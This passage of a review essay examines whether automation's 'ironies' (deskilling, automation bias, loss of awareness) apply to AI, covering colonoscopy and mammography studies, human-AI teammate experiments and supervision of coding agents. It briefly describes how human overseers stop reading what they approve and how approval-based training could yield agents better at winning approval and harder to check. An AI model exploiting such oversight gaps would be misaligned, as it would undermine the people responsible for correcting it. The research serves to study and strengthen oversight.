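How serious these problems are depends on how often assistants give wrong answers, which crash data can only check indirectly. Waymo's totals include crashes caused by bad advice, so such mistakes can't have been common or harmful enough to cancel out the overall reduction in crashes. The totals don't include cases where a taxi blocks a street or delays an ambulance without hitting anything.

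Remote assistants, unlike drivers in separate cars, can also be overwhelmed when many cars need help at the same time. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put many traffic lights out of action, and a number of Waymo's taxis stopped in the road. The company said its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes sent an assistant a request for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. A company that staffs for an average day could therefore have far too few assistants when the same problem affects the whole fleet.

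## Doctors reading images and performing colonoscopies

Medical AI usually has far less autonomy than a driverless taxi. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a camera through the bowel to look for growths called polyps. The AI draws a box on the video around anything that resembles a polyp, and the endoscopist judges whether it is one and removes it if necessary. With mammograms (breast X-rays), the AI typically marks suspicious areas or suggests a score, and a radiologist decides whether the woman needs more tests.

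These systems analyse information and leave the action to the doctor. If Onnasch's team was right that people's ability to take over suffers most once a machine starts choosing actions, the ironies should be weak here. Doctors also rarely have to take over from the AI mid-task. Medicine is therefore a good place to study deskilling and automation bias, but not the out-of-the-loop problem.

### The decline at four Polish centres

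The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025). They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a polyp that can turn into cancer. Doctors with higher rates prevent more bowel cancer.

Four Polish centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. The system turned on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared these unaided procedures with those from the three months before the centres introduced AI. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

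| Period | Procedures | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that doctors had come to rely on the boxes and were less motivated and focused without them.

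Unlike Casner's study of pilots, this one had earlier scores for comparison. But it had no comparison group of centres without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the decline. Poland's bowel-cancer screening programme stopped on 1 January 2022, which freed up appointments, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers could adjust for age and sex, but they didn't know the reason for the colonoscopy in more than a third of patients.

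Detection with the AI on was also no higher than before the AI was introduced. Deskilling could explain this if doctors searched less carefully and the AI compensated for only part of the loss. A change in patients could explain it equally well, because it would lower both later figures.

The five women among the 19 doctors account for roughly two-thirds of the missing detections. Their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Rates also fell furthest at the centres where they started highest. Some of this could be regression to the mean, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge, since three unusually good months tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

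If the loss was real, it may have mostly involved less dangerous growths. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy). But advanced adenomas are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest decline.

In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed calling the change "skill reallocation". A doctor who trusts the AI to spot polyps might put less effort into scanning each frame and more into exposing hidden parts of the bowel or judging which growths matter. They think this is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong, for example by scheduling regular practice with it switched off. The idea is reasonable, but the Polish data contain no evidence of a gain elsewhere to offset the lost detections.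 In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

Their hypothesis also matters for interpreting randomised trials, which have found that AI raises the adenoma detection rate by about 8 percentage points on average. If doctors in those trials did worse than usual without AI because they had got used to having it, the trials exaggerated its benefit.

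### Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
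|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on, and neither group did significantly worse after losing it. But the trial doesn't rule out a decline. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a final rate from about 23% to 31%, so a loss of five points is possible. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The trial also ignored polyps under 5 mm, so if the Polish doctors mostly got worse at finding small adenomas, a similar decline in Norway could have gone unnoticed.

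Pedersen and colleagues suggested another reason for the different results. When researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any deskilling might therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would make it closer to a lapse in attention than to the slow loss of skill that worried Bainbridge.

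Results from Japan fit poorly with this explanation. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura and colleagues (2025) studied a centre that had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, so its doctors also kept working both with and without it. Over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies, the doctors' detection rate without AI did not decline, and it improved among those who had started with a rate of at least 25%.

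Switching between aided and unaided work therefore doesn't always damage unaided detection. However, three years of ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomed the result but noted that some of the researchers had helped develop the AI. It also wrongly said that the Polish decline was concentrated among less experienced doctors, but every doctor in that study was highly experienced.

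More worryingly, Henry and East (2026) pointed out in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that doctors in the Japanese data had found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it, in equal-sized groups. They suggested that the AI's boxes draw attention to trivial growths and away from serious ones. Okumura's group answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, too large for AI to make much difference, and that the two groups of patients had probably differed in some unmeasured way. A difference between the groups seems the more likely explanation for cancers of this size, but only random assignment of patients could rule out Henry and East's explanation.

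All of these studies test deskilling, but they don't test the awareness or takeover links because they didn't measure what the doctors knew while they worked. The closest evidence on awareness is an experiment by Troya and colleagues, who tracked endoscopists' eyes and found that their gaze travelled less when the AI was on. The endoscopists may have been waiting for the AI's boxes instead of searching, or they may have been searching more efficiently.

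### Wrong advice on mammograms

The evidence that doctors follow bad advice is stronger. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust later ones, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

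| Radiologists | Average experience | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The figures for years of experience come from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023). When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists resisted it about twice as often as the others, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

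These figures exaggerate the danger in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) notes that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the experiment can't show how they would have done alone. Good suggestions may have helped them, which would explain part of the gap between the last two columns. A wrong BI-RADS rating also doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer.

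Two more experiments found that experience helps. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), wrong estimates of cancer risk lowered the accuracy of residents early in their training, but not that of more advanced residents.

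Expertise thus seems to partly protect doctors against automation bias. But this protection may depend on years of judging images without help, and doctors who train with AI from the start may get less of that practice. Bainbridge's fear about later generations is therefore relevant even if established doctors keep their skills.

AI can also mislead by failing to flag a cancer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI. Among the cancers that the AI missed, the typical reader caught 71% unaided but only 39% with the AI on. This study compared readers with their own unaided work, which Dratsch's experiment did not, so it gives a better idea of the harm. The readers' gaze changed only when the AI's prompts were wrong, which gives some support to the awareness link. But the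 study was small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusually large number of AI errors.

The problem may not be specific to AI. Sánchez cites another experiment in which doctors saw the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. If that holds generally, any second opinion that a doctor sees before forming a view carries some of the same risk. A hospital could reduce it by having doctors record their own judgement first, though this would use some of the time that AI saves.

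Training may not be enough either. In a randomised trial of 44 doctors with 20 hours of training in using AI, those who received deliberately flawed advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately than the others. Because all the doctors had been trained, the trial can't show whether the training helped.

These experiments are relevant to the design link, but they measure only the harm that wrong advice can do, not how often it occurs or how much correct advice helps.

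### A trial in which AI assigned the radiologists

The Swedish MASAI trial provides much of what the laboratory experiments lack. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard Swedish screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or AI-supported screening. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of the examinations went to a single radiologist.

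This gave the AI more autonomy than a system that only advises, because it determined how much human attention each woman's mammogram received. The arrangement also favored automation bias. A radiologist working alone on a mammogram that the AI has rated low-risk has a reason to relax and no colleague to catch a mistake.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
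| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers found between screening rounds, after screening missed them. They are the most useful outcome for testing the ironies because they include cancers that a radiologist overlooked after a reassuring AI score. The AI-supported group had higher sensitivity (the share of women with cancer whom screening correctly identifies) and equal specificity (the share of women without cancer whom it correctly clears), with 44% less reading work.

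Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, set out to show that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. The result narrowly met that standard, with a confidence interval from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

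AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but reduced interval cancers by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Finding them early could save lives, but some might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI is nevertheless the strongest medical evidence on the design link. Any automation bias among its radiologists did not outweigh the system's benefits. Dratsch's experiment does not contradict this, because it measured the effect of wrong advice, while MASAI measured the overall result with a real system that was usually right. The trial can't show whether the gain came from the risk scores, the marks or both.

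The study also provides no evidence on deskilling, because the researchers did not test how well the radiologists read without AI afterwards, and enrolment lasted only 20 months. A screening service that cut staff to match the lighter workload could also struggle to return to double reading if the AI failed, however skilled its remaining radiologists were.

### Dividing cases between doctor and AI

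MASAI kept a radiologist on every case. A hospital could instead let the AI handle some cases alone and leave the rest to doctors. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) tested the reasoning behind this idea with professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. The experiment varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have.

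The clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not do so consistently, even though they contained useful information. Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated the two as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same image.

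To see why independence matters, suppose a patient has a 10% chance of having pneumonia, and a certain shadow is four times as likely to appear in patients who have it as in those who don't. Seeing the shadow raises the odds of pneumonia from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%. If the AI reports the same shadow and the radiologist counts it again as new evidence, the odds rise to 16:9, or 64%, even though the radiologist has learned nothing new.

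Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best arrangement would usually assign a case to the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. If better training or displays helped radiologists combine the AI's prediction with their own judgment properly, giving them AI help could become the better choice.

People can undervalue AI advice on average and still accept it in the wrong cases, so Agarwal's finding that radiologists gave AI too little weight is consistent with Dratsch's finding that radiologists followed it when it was wrong. Both mistakes occur in mammography. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), the second reader missed 45 cancers, including 13 that the AI had correctly flagged and the reader had dismissed.

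Sánchez describes a similar result outside imaging, from a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, some with access to the language model GPT-4. Doctors with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. But the cases were written summaries, and with a real patient, a doctor first has to ask questions and do an examination.

Some screening programmes could already divide the work between AI and doctors. In a trial with 900 participants, an AI for diabetic eye disease identified 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of healthy people, with no specialist checking its results at the clinic. For mammograms, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports a simulation in which replacing the second reader with Google's AI cut reading time by 32% and raised cancer detection by 17.7%.

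But when the researchers ran the same system at 12 NHS sites, the images differed enough from the earlier ones that they had to reset the threshold for flagging a case. A doctor reading each scan might notice such a problem, but nobody would see it case by case if the AI worked alone.

Having doctors involved doesn't guarantee that they will notice an AI's mistakes either. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before an independent evaluation found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Doctors had seen its alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't count the patients it had missed. A hospital that hands cases over to AI would therefore need to compare the AI's results with what later happens to patients, and keep enough practised doctors to take the cases back.

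## People and an AI teammate in a shared workspace

The drivers, pilots and radiologists in the earlier cases mostly checked a machine's work or stood by to take over. An AI teammate does part of a joint task while the person does the rest. This could weaken the ironies, because people who are still working take in more than people who only watch. It could also make one of them worse, since a person absorbed in their own part may have little attention left for the AI's.

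Designers of such teammates often propose adaptive autonomy, in which the machine adjusts its own autonomy to the situation. Salikutluk, Schöpper and colleagues (2024) tested this with people in *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace*. People could instead set the level of autonomy themselves, but they may not change it. They cite a study by Alan and colleagues in which an AI helped people change electricity tariffs. Half the participants raised its autonomy to a middle setting, and the other half left it at the lowest.

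### One office, five versions of the agent

Fifty people played a computer game set in an office, each with an AI agent that appeared as a robot. A counter separated the person's side of the room from the robot's. Boxes of books and documents arrived, and the pair had eight minutes to put away as much as possible. Each document had to go into a folder with a label of the right colour. Only the person could pick up documents and only the robot could pick up labels, so they had to file documents together. Either could shelve books or answer the doorbell to accept a delivery. The person had a limited field of view and could easily miss the doorbell.

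Each shelved book or folder earned five points, and each piece of rubbish in the bin earned one. The researchers made five versions of the agent and assigned ten people to each, and everyone played three rounds. All five versions obeyed the person's commands, although the more autonomous ones could first suggest an alternative. The versions differed mainly in what the agent did when it had a reason to change jobs, such as the doorbell ringing while it was clearing rubbish.

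| Agent's autonomy | What it did when another job became more urgent | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Carried on with its current job | 206 |
| Low | Asked the person what to do | 197.4 |
| Moderate | Suggested an action and waited for approval | 203.3 |
| High | Changed jobs and informed the person | 210.9 |
| Adaptive | Any of these, depending on the situation | 220 |

The adaptive agent followed fixed rules, which the researchers based on five considerations:

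- how confident the agent was
- how much a failure would matter
- what the person was probably doing and could see
- which of the two could do the job better
- whether the person would have to change plans

The agent estimated which colour of label the person needed. It asked when its confidence was low, suggested a colour when its confidence was medium, and brought the label when its confidence was high. When a delivery came, the agent answered the door if the person was too far away or had not noticed, and asked the person to go if they were closer. When the agent ran out of books and the person was about to bring more, it waited without sending a message.

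### Where the adaptive agent's lead came from

According to the paper's abstract, teams performed best with the adaptive agent. It did have the highest average score, but none of the differences between the five versions was statistically significant. Its average was 9.1 points higher than the highly autonomous agent's, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Researchers would need roughly 250 people per version, rather than ten, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

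The adaptive agent's lead looks even less important because nearly all of it seems to have come from rubbish, which the researchers had told participants was a less important job. With the adaptive agent, people and robot together shelved an average of 25.4 books and completed 16.6 folders, worth 210 points. With the highly autonomous agent, they averaged 25.1 books and 17 folders, worth 210.5 points.

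The number of deliveries teams accepted differed significantly between agents, and was higher with the highly autonomous and adaptive agents than with the other three. This is unsurprising, because those two could answer the door without asking. But a delivery earned no points by itself. It refilled the boxes only up to a fixed limit, so it was most useful to teams that had already emptied them.

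The game was also probably not hard enough to reveal large effects, as Salikutluk and colleagues acknowledge. People gave the agent with no autonomy about 30 commands on average, compared with 16 for the highly autonomous one, and by directing it closely they scored almost as well.

Participants rated the adaptive agent as the most intelligent, but not the most capable. It scored 3.6 out of 5 for intelligence, compared with 2.6 for the highly autonomous agent, though only its lead over the agent with no autonomy was significant.

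### Wrong labels and unanswered messages

The researchers deliberately made the agent choose the wrong label colour some of the time. When it did, the highly autonomous version handed over the wrong label without asking. Most people either ordered a different label or switched to a document that matched the one they had. Only three people threw wrong labels away, discarding ten in total. These corrections took a little time but had little effect on the final score.

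People could compensate because the mistake was obvious and easy to fix. Someone holding a green document can see that a blue label is wrong, but a radiologist has no such cue when an AI rating is plausible but mistaken. Flathmann and McNeese, in *Understanding the Criticality of Human Adaptation when Designing Human-Centered AI Teammates*, also found in a 60-person experiment that people adapt to their AI teammates, even when those teammates change. A team can therefore score well with a poor agent because the human partner is doing extra work.

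People were much less responsive to the agent's messages. They reacted to only 27% of the low-autonomy agent's questions (598 of 2,181) and 15% of the highly autonomous agent's requests (22 of 140), probably for different reasons. The low-autonomy agent asked about 73 questions per round, or one every seven seconds, and answering them all would have left little time for anything else. The questions appeared as text on the screen, without a sound, and participants said they missed some while concentrating on their own work. To answer, they also had to move a hand from the keyboard to the mouse.

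The highly autonomous agent sent fewer than five requests per round, but each time it asked the person to do something different, such as putting books on a rack for the robot to sort. Participants often felt that these requests interrupted them or went against their plans. Sometimes they were about to do what the agent suggested anyway.

People accepted 66% of the moderate agent's suggestions but 42% of the adaptive agent's. This may be because the adaptive agent acted alone in the easy cases and asked mainly about the doubtful ones. If so, it left people with the harder decisions. Bainbridge similarly complained that designers leave operators with whatever the designers can't automate.

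None of this measures situation awareness. The researchers never paused the game to ask people what they knew about the robot or the boxes. The agent also never stopped working, so the experiment can't show how well people would have taken over. They couldn't have taken over the labels, because only the robot could pick them up.

The corrected labels suggest that people knew what the robot was doing where its work met their own, but they may have known much less about the rest of its work. Participants liked not having to think about the doorbell, and the adaptive agent answered it when they seemed not to have noticed. People who came to rely on this would have little reason to check the door, which would be a problem if the agent missed a delivery. Researchers could test this by freezing the game to ask participants whether the bell was ringing, and later having the agent stop answering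 it without warning.

### Better results and worse coordination

Other researchers have measured awareness in human-AI teams, but less often than performance. In *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*, O'Neill summarises his and his colleagues' 2022 review of 76 studies, of which 70 measured performance and 23 measured situation awareness. Higher autonomy tended to produce better outcomes, which seems to count against the ironies.

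Only 15 of the studies varied the agent's autonomy, and 11 of those did so by having the agent do more of the work. A team will usually get more done if one member takes on more tasks, so their results are mainly evidence about routine performance. The review also found that people with high spatial ability lost awareness as autonomy increased, while those with low spatial ability gained the most in performance. An average across everyone could hide both effects. O'Neill points out that the research took place in laboratories, with student teams doing simulated tasks that had few real consequences.

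Teams with an AI member also tended to do worse than all-human teams. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a 2026 review, reports that teams with an AI member score lower on coordinated awareness of the situation, especially when something unexpected happens. It attributes this to the AI failing to anticipate what others need and coordinate with them. This differs from Bainbridge's account of a bored operator who stops paying attention, because everyone in a team may be alert and still not know something important that a teammate did not pass on.

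*From testbeds to high-stakes work*, another review from 2026, concludes that whether more autonomy helps or harms depends on how people and AI share control, how smoothly responsibility passes between them, and whether the person can stay aware of what is happening.

### Less autonomy when the stakes are high

In *Adapt and Overcome*, Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues (2023) studied cyber incident response, which means detecting and containing attacks on computer systems. They asked 103 people to judge ten written scenarios involving an AI teammate, then interviewed 22 of them. Participants' preferences suggested setting the AI's autonomy according to how predictable each phase of the work was and how far formal procedures covered it. According to Salikutluk and colleagues, people also preferred more autonomy when the stakes were low, and less autonomy and more control when they were high.

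*Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) objects that the scenarios were hypothetical, which may have affected the answers. People might want a lot of control when they imagine an attack but welcome any help during a real one.

The preference is reasonable, but following it could create an out-of-the-loop problem. Suppose an AI handles routine alerts alone and returns control to the analysts when an attack looks serious. They would then take over at the most difficult moment, without having followed what led up to it. The AI would also have to recognise that the attack was serious, and the first signs may look routine. A survey can't show how often either problem would occur. An experiment would have to compare analysts who took over this way with others who had worked on the alerts from the start.

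### Newer experiments with real participants

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, reviewed 133 papers involving real participants and concluded that researchers often neglect adaptability. Some newer experiments address parts of the problem, but they don't answer the question about awareness.

In *NestRL* (2026), 25 people played a cooking game with AI partners. They rated a partner trained with the NestRL method as more adaptive than one trained with a competing method, and they felt less rushed working with it. However, the NestRL partner adapted how it played rather than how much it decided for itself. Each episode lasted only 40 seconds, which gave people little time to lose track of what was happening.

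A chatbot experiment in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) separated how much initiative an AI takes from whether that initiative helps the user. About 180 people used several versions of a chatbot to correct factual errors in a text. One version only made the corrections, another added sources without being asked, and a third simplified the text, which went against what the user wanted. The players in the office game similarly welcomed the robot's help with the door but disliked its attempts to change their plans. The chatbot experiment was part of a project to validate questionnaires about cooperation, so it concerns how people experience an AI rather than how well they could take over from it.

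Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025), in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, studied the effect of believing that a teammate is an AI. Teams of three steered a virtual spacecraft through rings. Each member controlled one kind of movement and saw only part of the scene. Ten teams consisted entirely of participants. In 12 others, the third member was an experimenter who was an expert at the task and was presented as an advanced AI called "Alice".

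The teams with Alice passed through fewer rings, even though they included an expert. Their other members also made more control movements and talked less. In the office game, people's corrections limited the damage from the agent's mistakes, but here extra activity was associated with worse results. Qin and colleagues suggest that reduced communication contributed. It can't be the whole explanation, because the gap also appeared in rounds where nobody was allowed to talk. The researchers ran the all-human teams first and recruited new people for the teams with Alice, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

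A military project may provide some of the missing evidence on awareness. In *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues describe a simulated setting for testing adaptive autonomy in air operations. They have run a pilot study and plan to examine situation awareness along with workload and trust.

### Teams in which the humans are simulated

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers simulate the people. Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026), in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, ran 1,482 sessions in which an AI agent analysed archaeological data, either alone or with one or two simulated human collaborators. They used the same language model, DeepSeek V3.2, for the agent and the collaborators. The collaborators differed only in their instructions. One was instructed to concentrate on data analysis, and the other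 on interpreting the question and the evidence.

The agent scored 0.71 out of 1 when it worked alone and 0.63 with both collaborators, whose useful suggestions were often left out of the final answer. The three-member team's score rose to 0.76 when its members first agreed on who knew what and who had to approve which actions. Better organisation seems to have helped these simulated teams, although the improvement over the agent alone was small compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

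A study with simulated collaborators can't show that working with an AI lowers human awareness. A simulated collaborator has only the text that the software gives it, which here included the shared chat and a record of its own actions, but not the full record of the team's actions. If it fails to account for one of the agent's actions, either the researchers left that action out or the model handled the text badly. Neither is much like a person who could see the whole screen but stopped looking. The model also doesn't get bored or stop to do something else, and its skills don't fade between sessions. In any case, Kotalwar and colleagues varied the team's membership and organisation rather than the agent's autonomy, so they weren't testing whether autonomy affects awareness.

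In the simulation, certain actions had to wait for a particular collaborator to approve or reject them. In the office game, real people ignored nearly three-quarters of the low-autonomy agent's questions, and a busy person might approve an action without reading it. Researchers could program a simulated person to do the same, but they would first need human data on how often this happens. They could then use the simulation to estimate how much damage inattention causes, but not to find out whether giving the agent more autonomy makes people less attentive.

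Simulated teams can still reveal designs in which important information never reaches the person, since even a fully attentive person would miss it. Kotalwar and colleagues present their simulation as a way to find ideas worth testing on people, and say that real users should test their approval system before anyone relies on it in high-stakes work.

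## AI agents in programming and office work

A coding agent is an AI system that can read and edit a programmer's files, run programs and act on the results, often taking many steps without asking. The programmer sets the goal and decides whether to accept the work. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) treats the programmer's role as supervision, adapting a framework that Thomas Sheridan, who helped develop the four-stage model of automation, built for older machines. Those machines mostly carried out instructions, whereas an agent also works out how to do the task. According to Anthropic, people who use its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

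### Endsley's five predictions

Endsley argued in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* that AI inherits Bainbridge's problems and adds five ironies of its own. She didn't present them as forecasts, but each implies something that researchers could check:

| Irony | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| AI is still not very intelligent | AI will not take over whole tasks |
| More intelligent and adaptive AI is harder to understand | People's idea of how the system works gets less accurate as the system improves |
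| More capable AI undermines people's efforts to compensate for its weaknesses | People fail to notice when they should pay closer attention |
| More intelligent AI is more obscure | People get worse at spotting its limits and biases, and at judging when to use it |
| More natural communication hides unreliability | People get worse at judging how far to trust an answer |

The first of Endsley's ironies has become the most outdated. She wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT could only rephrase the information in its database and predict the next words. She also thought machine learning handled new situations badly because it lacked a model of cause and effect. She concluded that AI would not take over tasks completely, so designers should focus on helping people make decisions.

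By February 2026, the evaluation group METR had estimated that one of Anthropic's models had a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person nearly five hours (Anthropic, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

It is harder to dismiss Endsley's claim, part of the first irony, that a truly intelligent system would recognise its own limits. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so it can detect some of its own uncertainty. But Anthropic warns that it may not stop at the right moments.

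The other four ironies don't depend on AI being unintelligent. As Endsley worded them, they should get worse as AI improves. But a more capable agent also needs correcting less often, so any loss of human understanding would cause trouble less often.

The second irony has changed in its details. Endsley expected AI to be hard to follow partly because it would keep learning during use. Coding agents instead change mainly when companies release new models or update the software around them. Users face much the same difficulty, since experience with an old version may be a poor guide to the new one.

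A proper test of these four predictions would compare more and less capable AI and measure how well people understood each. The experiments on programmers have mostly measured how well people understand the code. Endsley separates awareness of the task from awareness of the AI, so these experiments are better tests of the problems AI inherits from older automation than of the ones she thought were new.

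### How much of the argument comes from studies of agents

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) focus on the inherited problems and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anybody can review them, and it asks for approval so often that people stop reading what they approve. People also lose the skills they need to catch its mistakes.

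This is a position paper with no new data, so its strength depends on the studies it cites. Many of them did not involve agents:

| Claim | Main evidence cited | Did it come from people using agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers check agents' work with quick rules of thumb | Two studies of software developers | Yes |
| Developers grow distant from the code they review | One of those two studies | Yes |
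| People stop paying attention to what they approve | Anthropic's account of its own product, an anonymous online guide, a working paper and a drone study | Partly |
| People lose the ability to engage when a system seldom needs them | A study of people supervising drones | No |
| Monitoring reduces vigilance | Endsley and Kiris's 1995 experiment and the Polish colonoscopy study | No |
| Skills fade | The colonoscopy study and research on students using chatbots | No |
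| The brain works less hard | A study of people writing essays with ChatGPT | No |

The two studies of developers are the most relevant. One of them, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), explored how experienced developers supervise coding agents. Developers tended to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and to assume that code was correct if it passed its tests. But they also began supervising before the agent had written anything, while configuring it and planning the work. Because the study was exploratory, it can describe these habits but can't show that more autonomy made supervision worse. Passi co-wrote both studies of developers, so they are not independent.

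Evidence from other fields can still be useful, since watching an agent has much in common with watching a drone, but it is only as good as the original studies. On deskilling, Mitchell and colleagues cite the Polish colonoscopy results but not the Norwegian and Japanese studies that found no clear decline. The essay study found weaker brain connectivity in people writing with ChatGPT, which is unsurprising if they were doing less of the writing. A lasting loss would be more worrying, but only 18 of the 54 participants took part in the session that tested former ChatGPT users without it.

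Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a potential feedback loop. Companies train and evaluate AI partly on whether people approve of its work. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training could produce agents that are better at getting approval and harder to check. This is plausible, but they cite no study that has observed the whole loop.

Mitchell and colleagues have better evidence for Endsley's fifth irony. Endsley complained that ChatGPT gave confident answers without the sources people need to judge them. They cite later research that found people took both fluent writing and the mere presence of citations as signs of accuracy. Adding sources therefore doesn't solve the problem if people don't open them.

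Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies but do not test them. A user could write down a view before seeing the agent's, or regularly do the work without AI. An employer could plant known errors in an agent's output, much as airports insert fake threats into baggage scans, and see whether the reviewer catches them. This would also directly measure whether people are still paying attention, although they acknowledge that it is a form of workplace surveillance.

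### A randomised experiment on learning to program

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers learning Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. All of them used Python at least once a week, but none had used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete solutions. The other half worked without AI.

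Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. It tested the skills Shen and Tamkin thought people would need to supervise AI: finding errors, reading code and understanding Trio's main ideas. It did not test writing code.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the experiment. The difference was statistically significant (p = .01, d = 0.74). The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which would be 15 percentage points rather than 17. The groups differed most in finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which probably taught them this skill.

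The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference was not significant. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the chatbot. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used it:

| Use of the chatbot | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
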